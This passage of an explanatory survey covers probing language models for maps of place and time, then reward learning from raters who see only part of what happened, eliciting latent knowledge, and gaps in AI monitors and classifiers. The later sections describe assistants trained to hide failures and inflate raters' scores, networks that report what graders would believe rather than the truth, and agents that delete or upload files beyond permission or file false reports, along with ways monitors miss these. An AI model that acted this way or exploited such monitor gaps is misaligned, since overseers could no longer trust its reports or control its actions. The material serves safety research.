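| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
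| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia must therefore make such large errors more often, relative to its typical error, than the article vectors do.

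The article vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is already matched to the correct place, which a language model has to work out from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the place list. Barenholtz does not treat the comparison as a fair one, but the vectors show that once it is clear which place a name refers to, fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's score.

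Barenholtz also looked at which words have vectors similar to those of place names in different parts of the world. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western places to words tied to American universities, such as "Purdue". Each of these words is only a hint about a place's coordinates, but a probe can combine thousands of them.

Some information is available from the spelling of a name alone. About a quarter of the world names originally ended with a state or province, and Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged them into forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which still contain the state. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² on the world and US lists. It then measures how much of the remaining gap the language model closes:

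(probe score − spelling score) / (best possible score − spelling score)

If spelling alone scores 0.50, the probe scores 0.85 and the best possible score is 1, the probe achieves 0.35/0.50 = 70% of the possible improvement over spelling. The actual figures were between 63% and 77%, so the language models supplied much more than the spelling of the names.

### Country and position within the country

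Barenholtz used a group oracle to find out what the language models' extra accuracy consists of. The oracle is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2's. An R² of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that a model represents anything more detailed than countries.

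Barenholtz then tested directly for detail within countries by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and true coordinates and correlating the remainders. The oracle scores 0 on this test because it predicts the same position for every place in a country. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Getting the country right would therefore have improved the predictions more than the detail within countries did.

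These correlations understate how much detail the activations contain. A probe for the whole world reduces its error most by separating distant countries, so training gives little weight to small differences between neighbouring towns. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could explain lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39.

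Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.80 on Gurnee and Tegmark's US list also suggests that the model encodes more detail than the country, since every place on the list is in the same one. Knowing the state could explain much of that score, so interpreting it requires a comparison with a state oracle, which predicts location from the state alone. Barenholtz did not analyse the US list.

The same test is less informative for dates. An oracle given the century of a person's death reaches an R² of 1.00 because the list spans nearly 2,800 years. But Llama-2-7B's median error on the larger test set was 95 years, so it often gets the century wrong, and its correlation within centuries was only 0.12. Llama-2 seems to have a rough timeline that puts people in approximately the right era, rather than a set of precise century labels with no order.

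The success of static vectors also doesn't show that language models lack a map, because word associations can contain one, as the wave theory of embeddings predicts. Barenholtz presents the results as a limit on what decoding can prove, and leaves open whether the language models' advantage comes from richer associations or something else. The largest model in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

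### Leaving out a continent or an era

Predicting locations is harder for a probe when a whole continent is left out of its training data than when one country is, because few of the places it trained on are nearby. None of the methods Barenholtz tested could predict locations well on a continent that was left out. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the mean. When the Americas were left out, its median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

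But this test can fail even when a model has a perfect map. Suppose a model stores each place's exact longitude as two numbers, its cosine and sine. A linear probe trained on places spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees east would fit their longitudes with an R² of 0.99, but it would put New York, which is at 74 degrees west, at about 70 degrees east. The error would come from the probe, whose linear approximation works on only half the globe. There is no evidence that Llama-2 stores longitude this way, but the example shows why failure on a missing continent is only weak evidence against a map, even though success would be strong evidence for one.

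The language models did better than the static vectors on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out each in turn. Llama-2 reached an overall R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested scored below 0. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years and GloVe's was 183. But Llama-2's median error was 509 years for the earliest period, which ended in 1150, so extending the timeline beyond known periods is evidently much harder than filling a gap between them.

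Feuerstein and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial embedding models, using a time axis drawn from a few early and late texts. In one model, an axis drawn from three pairs of American presidential speeches put about 90% of pairs of speeches in the right order. In newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, an axis drawn from two dates ordered the days between them well but did not reliably order earlier or later days. The researchers think the axis reflects gradual changes in what the news was about, rather than a general representation of time.

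For places, their predicted order had a correlation of 0.94 with true longitude and 0.80 with latitude. They could also order cities from Tokyo eastwards to Manhattan, across the line where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. This might mean the model represents longitude as a loop, but the texts in this test included each city's country, which may have been enough to order most of the cities.

Performance in regions missing from the training data also depends on how the model receives a location. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe the surroundings of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London from their locations. Models given coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions of places in the training data, but an encoding that gives nearby places similar numbers worked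 better in regions left out of training. The written coordinates of two nearby places can differ in several tokens, so the models had to learn which coordinates were neighbours. These experiments test what further training adds, but they show why accurate recall of known places is a poor guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

### Networks with random weights

Random weights can pass information from the input to a probe, as the earlier experiments with untrained networks showed. In an extreme example from *Position* (2024), a probe partly recovered coordinates from an untrained network whose input contained noisy versions of them.

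When a language model receives only a name, it first looks up a vector for each token, and training has shaped those vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that kept these vectors in a small model, Pythia-160m, and replaced the weights of all later layers with random ones. A probe for coordinates still reached an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer, only slightly worse than with the trained layers.

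The later layers contribute more in larger models. Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's token vectors over each place name and obtained an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both in the best layer. Much of the geography can already be read from the token vectors, so by Li and colleagues' definition, only part of Llama-2's map counts as learned.

### Changing a location inside the model

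Static vectors produce no output that an intervention could change, so this baseline can't test whether a language model uses its map. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled their probes. In Llama-2-7B, they set one such neuron to a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". In all three examples, changing that neuron alone could change the decade the model predicted.

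They also switched off two neurons linked to location and recorded which predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these were mostly predictions of places' climate types. For the other, many were predictions of the word "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model evidently uses these neurons, but the results are as consistent with features for regions as with coordinates.

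In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited whole representations of cities in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They changed the activations in a middle layer to make a probe's estimate of a city's location more or less accurate, then had the model name the city's country. Edits that made the estimate less accurate reduced the share of correct answers by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while edits that made it more accurate raised the share by only 0.2 points.

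Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing as well as it could, so better locations had little to add. But edits can keep pushing a prediction further from the truth, and these may have moved the activations so far from their normal range that they disrupted other information too. A more specific test gave a weaker result. When Chen and colleagues edited Tokyo's representation to give the location of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. That prediction came from a classifier they had trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own next word.

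Edits to the taxi models were more convincing because they moved the taxi to a chosen intersection and produced the correct turn from there. Asking for a country also can't show whether the model has a map or a list of countries, since changing either would change the answer. It would be better to ask about distance or direction within one country. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) describes a suitable method for numerical properties, moving a representation in steps along one direction and checking whether the model's stated quantity consistently rises or falls.

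Related experiments study positions described in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for six relations. Adding one of these directions just before the model answered made it name the corresponding relation in 74% of cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left" but 5% for "behind". Because the model was asked to name the relation, the edit may only have made one word more likely, without changing any internal layout of the objects. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports mixed results on other spatial tasks. Copying activations between prompts reliably shifted the models' answers, but probes reached an R² of at most 0.40, and the representations did not persist from one task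 to another.

A model can also answer such questions without placing everything on one map or line. A model told that Ann is older than Beth and Beth is older than Carol could put all three on a scale of ages, or it could store two separate links and combine them when asked about Ann and Carol. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* by combining activations from different prompts and observing which relationships the models then inferred. The models mainly stored separate links. The prompts each described only three people or things, so the finding may not apply to geography learned in training.

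### Maps drawn from a model's answers

Researchers can also ask a model about places and draw a map from its answers. *GPT4GEO* (2023) describes asking GPT-4 for the distances between pairs of cities and for the elevation at points along three lines through the Alps and northern Italy. The elevations were roughly right. Explicit statements in the training text are a likely source, since counts of word pairs may contain little information about altitude.

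The essay *how does a blind model see the earth* describes a more systematic test. The author gave many language models one latitude and longitude at a time, usually at 2-degree intervals, and asked whether the point was over land or water. The colour of each point on the map shows the probability the model gave to "Land". For models that don't reveal their probabilities, the author usually asked four times and counted the answers (Willison, 2025, *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*).

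The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, put land everywhere. A model with 7 billion parameters produced separate blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and many of the largest models drew recognisable continents. The author argues that the smaller models had learned something about distance, because memorised facts about cities would have produced scattered spots of land instead of smooth blobs.

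This test doesn't involve fitting a probe, so the shape of the map can't come from the researcher's labels. However, the model has to connect written coordinates to places, which might be hard even for a person who can draw a good map from memory. One reader of the essay had earlier asked GPT-4 to draw countries with computer code, and thought the drawings showed more knowledge than the coordinate questions did. Further training can also change the map. One model's programming version did much worse than its standard version, although both came from the same base model. One map had a visible cross where the latitude and longitude are the same number, so the digits themselves were affecting the answers.

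### Checking a new probing result

Suppose a probe predicts the altitude of towns from a language model's activations with an R² of 0.7. A researcher could check what this means with six controls, in the following order:

1. Fit the same probe to static vectors for the same towns, using both averaged word vectors and vectors for the correct Wikipedia articles. If these also reach 0.7, fixed word associations are enough to explain the score.
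2. Predict each town's altitude from the average for its country or mountain range. If this group oracle scores 0.7 or more, the model may have learned only which group a town belongs to.
3. Subtract the group averages from the predicted and true altitudes, and correlate what remains. If the correlation is low, remove the group information from the activations and train a new probe, because the first one may have ignored small differences.
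4. Leave out whole groups when training the probe. Start with a mountain range whose altitudes fall within the range of the remaining data, then try one that is higher than all the others. Failure on the second is weaker evidence against the model.
5. Fit the probe to a copy of the network with random weights, and to a copy that keeps the trained token vectors but has random later layers. The gap between the second copy and the real model shows what the trained layers add.
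6. Edit the activations so that the probe reads a different altitude, and ask the model at what temperature water boils in the town. If the model uses the altitude, its answer should fall by about one degree Celsius for every 300 metres the edit adds, while its answer about which country the town is in should stay the same.

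## Reward models trained by people who saw only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training then adjusts the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is meant to learn how much people value what the main model does, and researchers can't look that up the way they can check a probe for a town's altitude against an atlas, since altitude doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If the raters saw only part of what happened, their choices depend on what they believed about the rest.

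*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### What comparisons reveal when raters see everything

Let s be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and let G(s) be its return, meaning the total reward over all its steps. The usual model of a rater is

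P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number β measures how reliably the rater picks the better attempt. If β is 1, the rater picks an attempt with a return of 3 in 73% of comparisons against an attempt with a return of 2, and in 88% of comparisons against one with a return of 1.

The reward model gives each attempt a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. With unlimited data, the best scores reproduce the true choice frequencies. Each frequency p corresponds to exactly one difference in return, log(p / (1 − p)) / β, so the comparisons determine every difference. Results in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) imply that comparisons of complete attempts determine the return function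 up to an added constant. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

This result relies on raters making mistakes in a particular way. A rater who always picked the better attempt would reveal only the order of the returns. Returns of 1, 2 and 2.5 would then lead to the same choices as returns of 1, 2 and 100. But a policy should give up a guaranteed return of 2 for an even chance of the lowest or highest return only in the second case. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the rater sees the attempts in full.

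### What standard training infers from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop the assumption of a full view. In their model, an attempt s produces an observation O(s), such as a log file. The rater assigns a probability B(s′ | o) to each attempt s′ that could lie behind the observation o, and compares the expected returns. If developers train a reward model as though the rater had seen everything, it learns

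G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible attempts s′. In words, every attempt gets the return that the rater would expect after seeing its observation.

Suppose an assistant runs a program for a user, and a rater sees only the screen. When the screen shows no errors, the rater assigns a probability of 0.9 to success, which has a return of 1, and 0.1 to a failure that the assistant has hidden, which has a return of −1. Both cases therefore score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the assistant leaves an error on the screen, the rater knows that the program failed, and the return is 0.

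If the program works half the time, an assistant that reports its failures has an average return of 0.5 and an average score of 0.4. One that hides them has an average return of 0 but an average score of 0.8. Training on the scores therefore teaches the assistant to hide failures.

Lang and colleagues define two ways such training can go wrong. The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G. Each is 0 when the error is in the other direction. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and average score are both higher. The assistant that hides failures meets this definition, because its average overestimation error is 0.9 and the honest assistant's is 0.

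A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true return is lower too. Suppose a more suspicious rater thinks that a screen without errors is equally likely to mean success or hidden failure. A silent success then scores 0. The assistant could prove its success with a long log, but the rater finds the log tedious, so the return is only 0.7. Training would favour the log because it still scores higher than a silent success. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week and has no time left to plan the next week.

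At least one of these problems provably occurs when each attempt always produces the same observation and training finds a policy that has the highest possible average score but is not truly the best. The trained policy is compared with a truly best policy that does not have the highest score. A policy's average score minus its true average return equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the trained policy, which has a higher score and a lower return than the best policy. The trained policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification, or both. The same problems affect direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

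A rater who knew exactly which policy produced the attempts and reasoned perfectly would be right on average. If the assistant succeeds half the time and hides one failure in nine, the rater would be correct to believe that a screen without errors means success with probability 0.9. But once training has changed the assistant so that it hides every failure, such a screen means success only half the time, and a belief of 0.9 is far too high.

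### What stays ambiguous when the rater's beliefs are known

Part of the problem is that the developer used the wrong model of the rater. Suppose instead that the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, uses them to interpret the choices and has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ then predicts the same choice probabilities as the true G if and only if

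G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

for some constant c. **B** is the table of the rater's beliefs, with one row per observation and one column per attempt. Its kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. **Γ** is the rule that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of an attempt. Its image, im **Γ**, contains every change to the returns that some change in those rewards could produce. The changes that belong to both sets form the ambiguity. The feedback determines G up to a constant exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero.

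In the example, adding 0.1 to the return of success and subtracting 0.9 from that of hidden failure changes no comparison, because 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The two changes cancel, like those of the thermometer that reads too high in a cooler room. Any multiple of this change also cancels, including negative ones:

| What happened | True return | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
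| Success, no errors on screen | 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Hidden failure, no errors on screen | −1 | −1.9 | 1.7 |
| Failure with a visible error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected return when the screen shows no errors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

No amount of this feedback is enough for a reward model to learn how bad a hidden failure is, or even that it is worse than success. If the reward model scored hidden failure above success, an assistant trained on it would have a reason to fail on purpose and hide it.

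More varied observations can remove the ambiguity even if the rater never learns the truth about any single attempt. Suppose the screen also has an unreliable status light. When the light is green, the rater believes the probability of success is 0.9 and that of hidden failure is 0.1, as before. When it is amber, the rater thinks the two are equally likely. The expected returns are then 0.8 for green and 0 for amber. If a and b are the returns of success and hidden failure, the expected returns differ by 0.4(a − b). From the comparisons, we can tell that this difference is 0.8, so a − b must be 2, which is correct.

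The structure of the rewards can also help. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the rater can't tell a silent success from an assistant that skipped the job. But the rewards for the states involved in skipping also appear in attempts that the rater can identify with certainty, so feedback on those attempts determines the return of skipping. The feedback also determines the average return of skipping and silent success, and together these two values determine the return of silent success.

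Both solutions require the developer to know what the rater believes. If the developer thought the rater took an amber light to mean a 0.6 chance of success, when the rater took it to mean 0.5, the inferred gap between success and hidden failure would be 2.67 instead of 2. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, if the ambiguity has vanished. But their bound on these errors is weak when the rater's beliefs hardly differ between observations.

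### Tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated tasks. In each, an assistant can install one software package and then try to install a second, and a simulated rater sees only a log. In the first task, the assistant can hide error messages, so when no message appears, it either hid a failure or didn't try. In the second, a successful installation produces a message only if the assistant turns on detailed logging. The table shows what the assistant did about the second package after each kind of training.

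| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training that accounts for the rater's beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors can be hidden | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Installs, hiding errors | Installs, hiding errors |
| Errors can be hidden | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs with normal logging | Doesn't try (best policy) |
| Success is silent | 50% | 90% success | Doesn't try | Installs with normal logging (best policy) |
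| Success is silent | 50% | 10% success | Installs with detailed logging | Installs with normal logging (best policy) |

Standard training never found the best policy in these four cases. In the first, hiding errors had an average return of 3, but the rater estimated it at 4.5. Normal logging would have had a return of 3.5. With the penalties used here, standard training favoured hiding errors over normal logging unless the rater put the probability of a hidden failure above five sixths.

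Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. When the chance of success is below a third, the assistant should stop after the first package, but standard training never teaches it to, however suspicious the rater is. Stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, while trying with errors hidden has some chance of a visible success.

Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. The feedback determines only the average return of these two kinds of success, so a reward model can assign far too high a return to the kind where the assistant had arranged to hide errors. The second case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

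These tests confirm the mathematics, but the training used the simulated rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which no developer has for real people. Lang and Forré cite more direct evidence that the underlying problem is real. In experiments, language models trained on human feedback misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and code.

### Modelling beliefs about features

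People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré therefore assume that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Let λ(s) list how strongly each feature is really present in an attempt s, ε(o) how strongly the rater believes each to be present after observing o, and R how much the rater values each feature. Then

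true return = λ(s)·R and rater's score = ε(o)·R

Both are dot products with the same values R, so a learner can work out R from the scores and then apply it to the real features.

Suppose a valid program is worth 3 and a security flaw lowers that by 5. A rater who overlooks the flaw in a valid program scores it 3. If the rater overlooks every flaw, the scores are equally consistent with a flaw being worth 5 or −5. But if the rater notices the flaw in one other valid program and scores it −2, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −5 and correct the score of the program whose flaw the rater missed from 3 to −2.

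In general, the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible attempt are a weighted sum of the features the rater believes are present in the observations. This requires the rater to notice every kind of problem at least sometimes. As with the 2% of levels that had a randomly placed coin, a few contrasting cases can provide information that many similar ones lack.

This approach requires the learner to have information about which flaws are really there and which ones the rater noticed. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's activations to represent the features that are really there. For the features the rater believes are there, they suggest using the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. They prove that the developer doesn't need to identify the rater's actual features, provided that the model's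 activations can express them and no ambiguity remains.

The simplest proposal applies when the raters' only disadvantage is missing information. The developer would train the reward model only on what the raters saw, then use it to score complete records. If the reward model reads the complete records during training, it learns to give hidden failures a score of 0.8.

Lang and Forré report no experiments, and it is unclear whether the prompt would work. A model can imitate a person's answers without its activations changing to match the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré cite studies in which activations indicated whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false.

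### Differences between raters that the data leave out

A reward model can also lack information that affected the raters' choices, such as who they were or what instructions they had. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on university applications. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Training on all users' combined feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms those who need it.

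Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training then ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. With n possible outputs, the Borda count of output a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b)

where the sum runs over every output b, and comparing a with itself counts as ½. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any score to any output.

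Borda counts can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B. But the Borda count of A is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 and that of B is (0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.63, so the reward model scores B higher. Without C, it would have scored A higher. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which others the developer included in the comparisons.

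Comparisons also don't show how much each group gains or loses. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 100. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 100 = 19.2, yet 80% of comparisons favor the response that leaves it out. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 1 unit, but the average would be −0.6.

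This is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, in which choice frequencies reveal the size of a preference. The theorem assumes that an 80–20 split comes from one rater who wavers between two options because their returns are close. The same split can come from two groups whose members never waver, in which case it reflects the groups' relative sizes. A learner that sees only the combined choices for a single pair can't tell these cases apart.

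Numerical ratings would avoid part of the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to raters' utilities by least squares recovers the average utility. But raters would have to use the scale in the same way, and someone who cares a great deal could exaggerate their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in comparisons too.

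A developer who knows the hidden context can record it, just as recording the lamp's colour helped distinguish the machine's modes. For cases where the developer doesn't know it, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. When they gave less credit to answers with a wide range of scores, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers from a chatbot that a user had tricked into ignoring its safety rules.

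### Reporting the truth or what a rater would believe

Raters who can't see what happened could ask the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a network trained to predict what a security camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, a disastrous future can look fine in the footage. The network may represent the tampering, since that helps it predict the images, even though the images don't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such a network to report the information it has about events that people can't see.

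When a network is trained by asking it questions and rewarding correct answers, people can grade only the answers they can check, and at least two strategies could earn full marks on those. An honest reporter gives the answer to which the network assigns the highest probability. What Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator gives the answer that a person looking at the camera would believe. If the graders were right about all 1,000 training questions, both strategies would give the same answers. They would differ if someone tampered with the camera to hide a problem, because the human simulator would still report that all was well.

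Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this in theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the network considers most probable. A network with little information can therefore give an honest answer that is wrong. They prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable network with enough information gives truthful answers whenever its answers are honest. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty, as long as the grading is correct.

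The outcome is worse when graders make mistakes that a network can learn to predict. Suppose graders get 2% of the questions wrong, always because of the same kind of optical illusion. An honest network that isn't fooled by the illusion scores 98%, while a simulator scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this situation, every network that gets the best possible score from the graders under all conditions is a simulator.

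Perfect grading during training doesn't remove the risk. The main theorem covers training methods that depend only on a network's behaviour and have no preference among networks that perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce a simulator if the graders would make mistakes in any situation outside the training data.

The theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one. Real training favours some networks over others that perform equally well, as the agent that went for the yellow gem showed. A bias towards simple functions might favour honesty, because a simulator has to model people as well as the world. But a network trained on human writing may already contain a good model of what people believe, and its own representation of a tampered camera could be hard to translate into words. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and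 the network describe the world with the same variables, so their theorems don't cover this translation problem.

Most proposed remedies try to improve the grading by adding sensors, fully investigating some cases, or having other AI systems point out flaws. Lang and Forré cite a study in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. These measures reduce the number of situations in which honest and simulated answers differ, but the main theorem still applies if any such situation remains. Grading only easy questions has the same limitation, because it keeps predictable mistakes out of the training data but doesn't determine how the network will answer the hard ones.

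Friedl and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to include information from inside the network in the feedback. The main theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only training based on behaviour. Some researchers have found directions in activations that predict whether a statement is true, though Lang and Forré note that others interpret these findings differently. A probe fitted to human labels also faces the original ambiguity, because if every training label is right, "true" and "a person would believe this" both fit the labels perfectly.

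Developers can check which strategy a network has learned by creating situations where they know more than the graders did. They could tamper with one camera, film the room with a second, and ask the network what happened. A network that describes only what the first camera shows is either reporting what the graders would believe or never inferred the tampering. Adding such cases to the training data would teach it to report this kind of tampering, but it could do so by predicting what someone who saw both recordings would believe.

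## Predicting the gaps in a monitor, classifier or judge

Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. A monitor reads the log of an AI agent's actions and flags harmful ones, a classifier sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe, and a judge grades or compares answers. A deception probe uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is lying. Developers train or tune most of these overseers on labelled examples, so they can often predict what an overseer will miss from how its examples were produced.

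Many of the examples are artificial, because real misconduct is hard to collect. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test set of logs from agents doing AI research, some of which cheated to improve their results. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so the researchers combined 41 logs of natural cheating with 128 in which they had inserted it. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which studied agents that operate computers, researchers found 158 naturally occurring misaligned actions. Only a sixth were of the harmful kind they most needed, so they created more. Staging misconduct makes the labels accurate, because the researchers know what they inserted, but it can also give all the staged examples something in common that real ones lack.

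### Five questions about the training data

An auditor can list the properties an overseer needs to know and ask five questions about each, stopping at the first unfavourable answer:

1. Did the training record contain any trace of the property? If not, predict *absent*, meaning that the overseer's verdicts won't depend on it.
2. Did the property vary across the training cases? If not, predict absent, because the data contain no contrast to learn from.
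3. Could the labeller see it? If not, the labels followed something the labeller could see, so predict *replaced by a cue*.
4. Did it always come with a cue, such as a writing style or a source? If so, predict replaced by a cue.
5. Did the training target require it? If the target required only a rough version, predict *coarse only*. If it required nothing about the property, predict absent.

If every answer is favourable, predict *present*.

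*BenchShield* (2026), a study of agents that could cheat on tests of their abilities, gives an example of a missing trace. The agents' ordinary logs showed what they had tried, but almost never whether an attempt had affected the reward. People could tell in some cases only because separate reward records had survived.

Labellers may also not know why a model did something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. A labeller can see that an answer is false, but not whether the model is trying to mislead Alice or merely reacting to her name. If the labeller marks all such answers as deceptive, a detector could score perfectly by recognising the reaction to her name.

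For the fourth question, suppose one model wrote all 500 harmful logs in a training set and another wrote all 500 harmless ones. A rule based on harm and a rule based on the first model's style then fit the labels equally well. If the developer adds 50 harmless logs by the first model, the style rule gets 50 of the 1,050 labels wrong, while the harm rule still gets them all right.

### A monitor trained on staged incidents

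Suppose a developer trains a monitor on 1,000 logs of coding agents working in a test environment. A language model has inserted an incident into half of the logs, either a command that deletes or uploads files without permission or a false final report. It has inserted a permitted command or a true report into the other half. In every log with a permitted command, the user has written something like "go ahead", while no user in the incident logs mentions permission.

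Contractors then label each log "incident" or "no incident". Because the logs are long, the contractors read only the user's messages, the agent's commands and its final report. The monitor also receives the output of the commands.

| Property | Answer that decides the prediction | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The command deletes files | All five are favourable | Present | The monitor misses many deletions made with commands that weren't in the training logs |
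| How severe the damage is | The label is only "incident" or "no incident" | Coarse only | Among incidents, the monitor's scores rise with engineers' ratings of the damage |
| The target system is real | Every log came from a test environment | Absent | Scores differ consistently between pairs of logs that differ only in evidence that the target is real |
| The repository receiving an upload is public | The logs don't record it | Absent | The monitor flags uploads to public repositories more often than similar uploads to private ones |
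| The file's owner consented | Approving words always came with consent | Replaced by a cue | The monitor flags the deletion of one file when the user approved deleting another |
| The final report is true | Contractors couldn't see the command outputs | Replaced by a cue | The monitor separates false reports from true ones that sound equally careful |

The problem in the consent row resembles one in a real system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action without asking the user. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but didn't mention overwriting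 the shared history. This classifier follows written instructions, so its errors need not come from staged training data and may occur because consent is hard to judge.

The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The two tests covered different kinds of action, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of staging. But a developer who had run only the artificial test would have underestimated how often the classifier misses the real actions.

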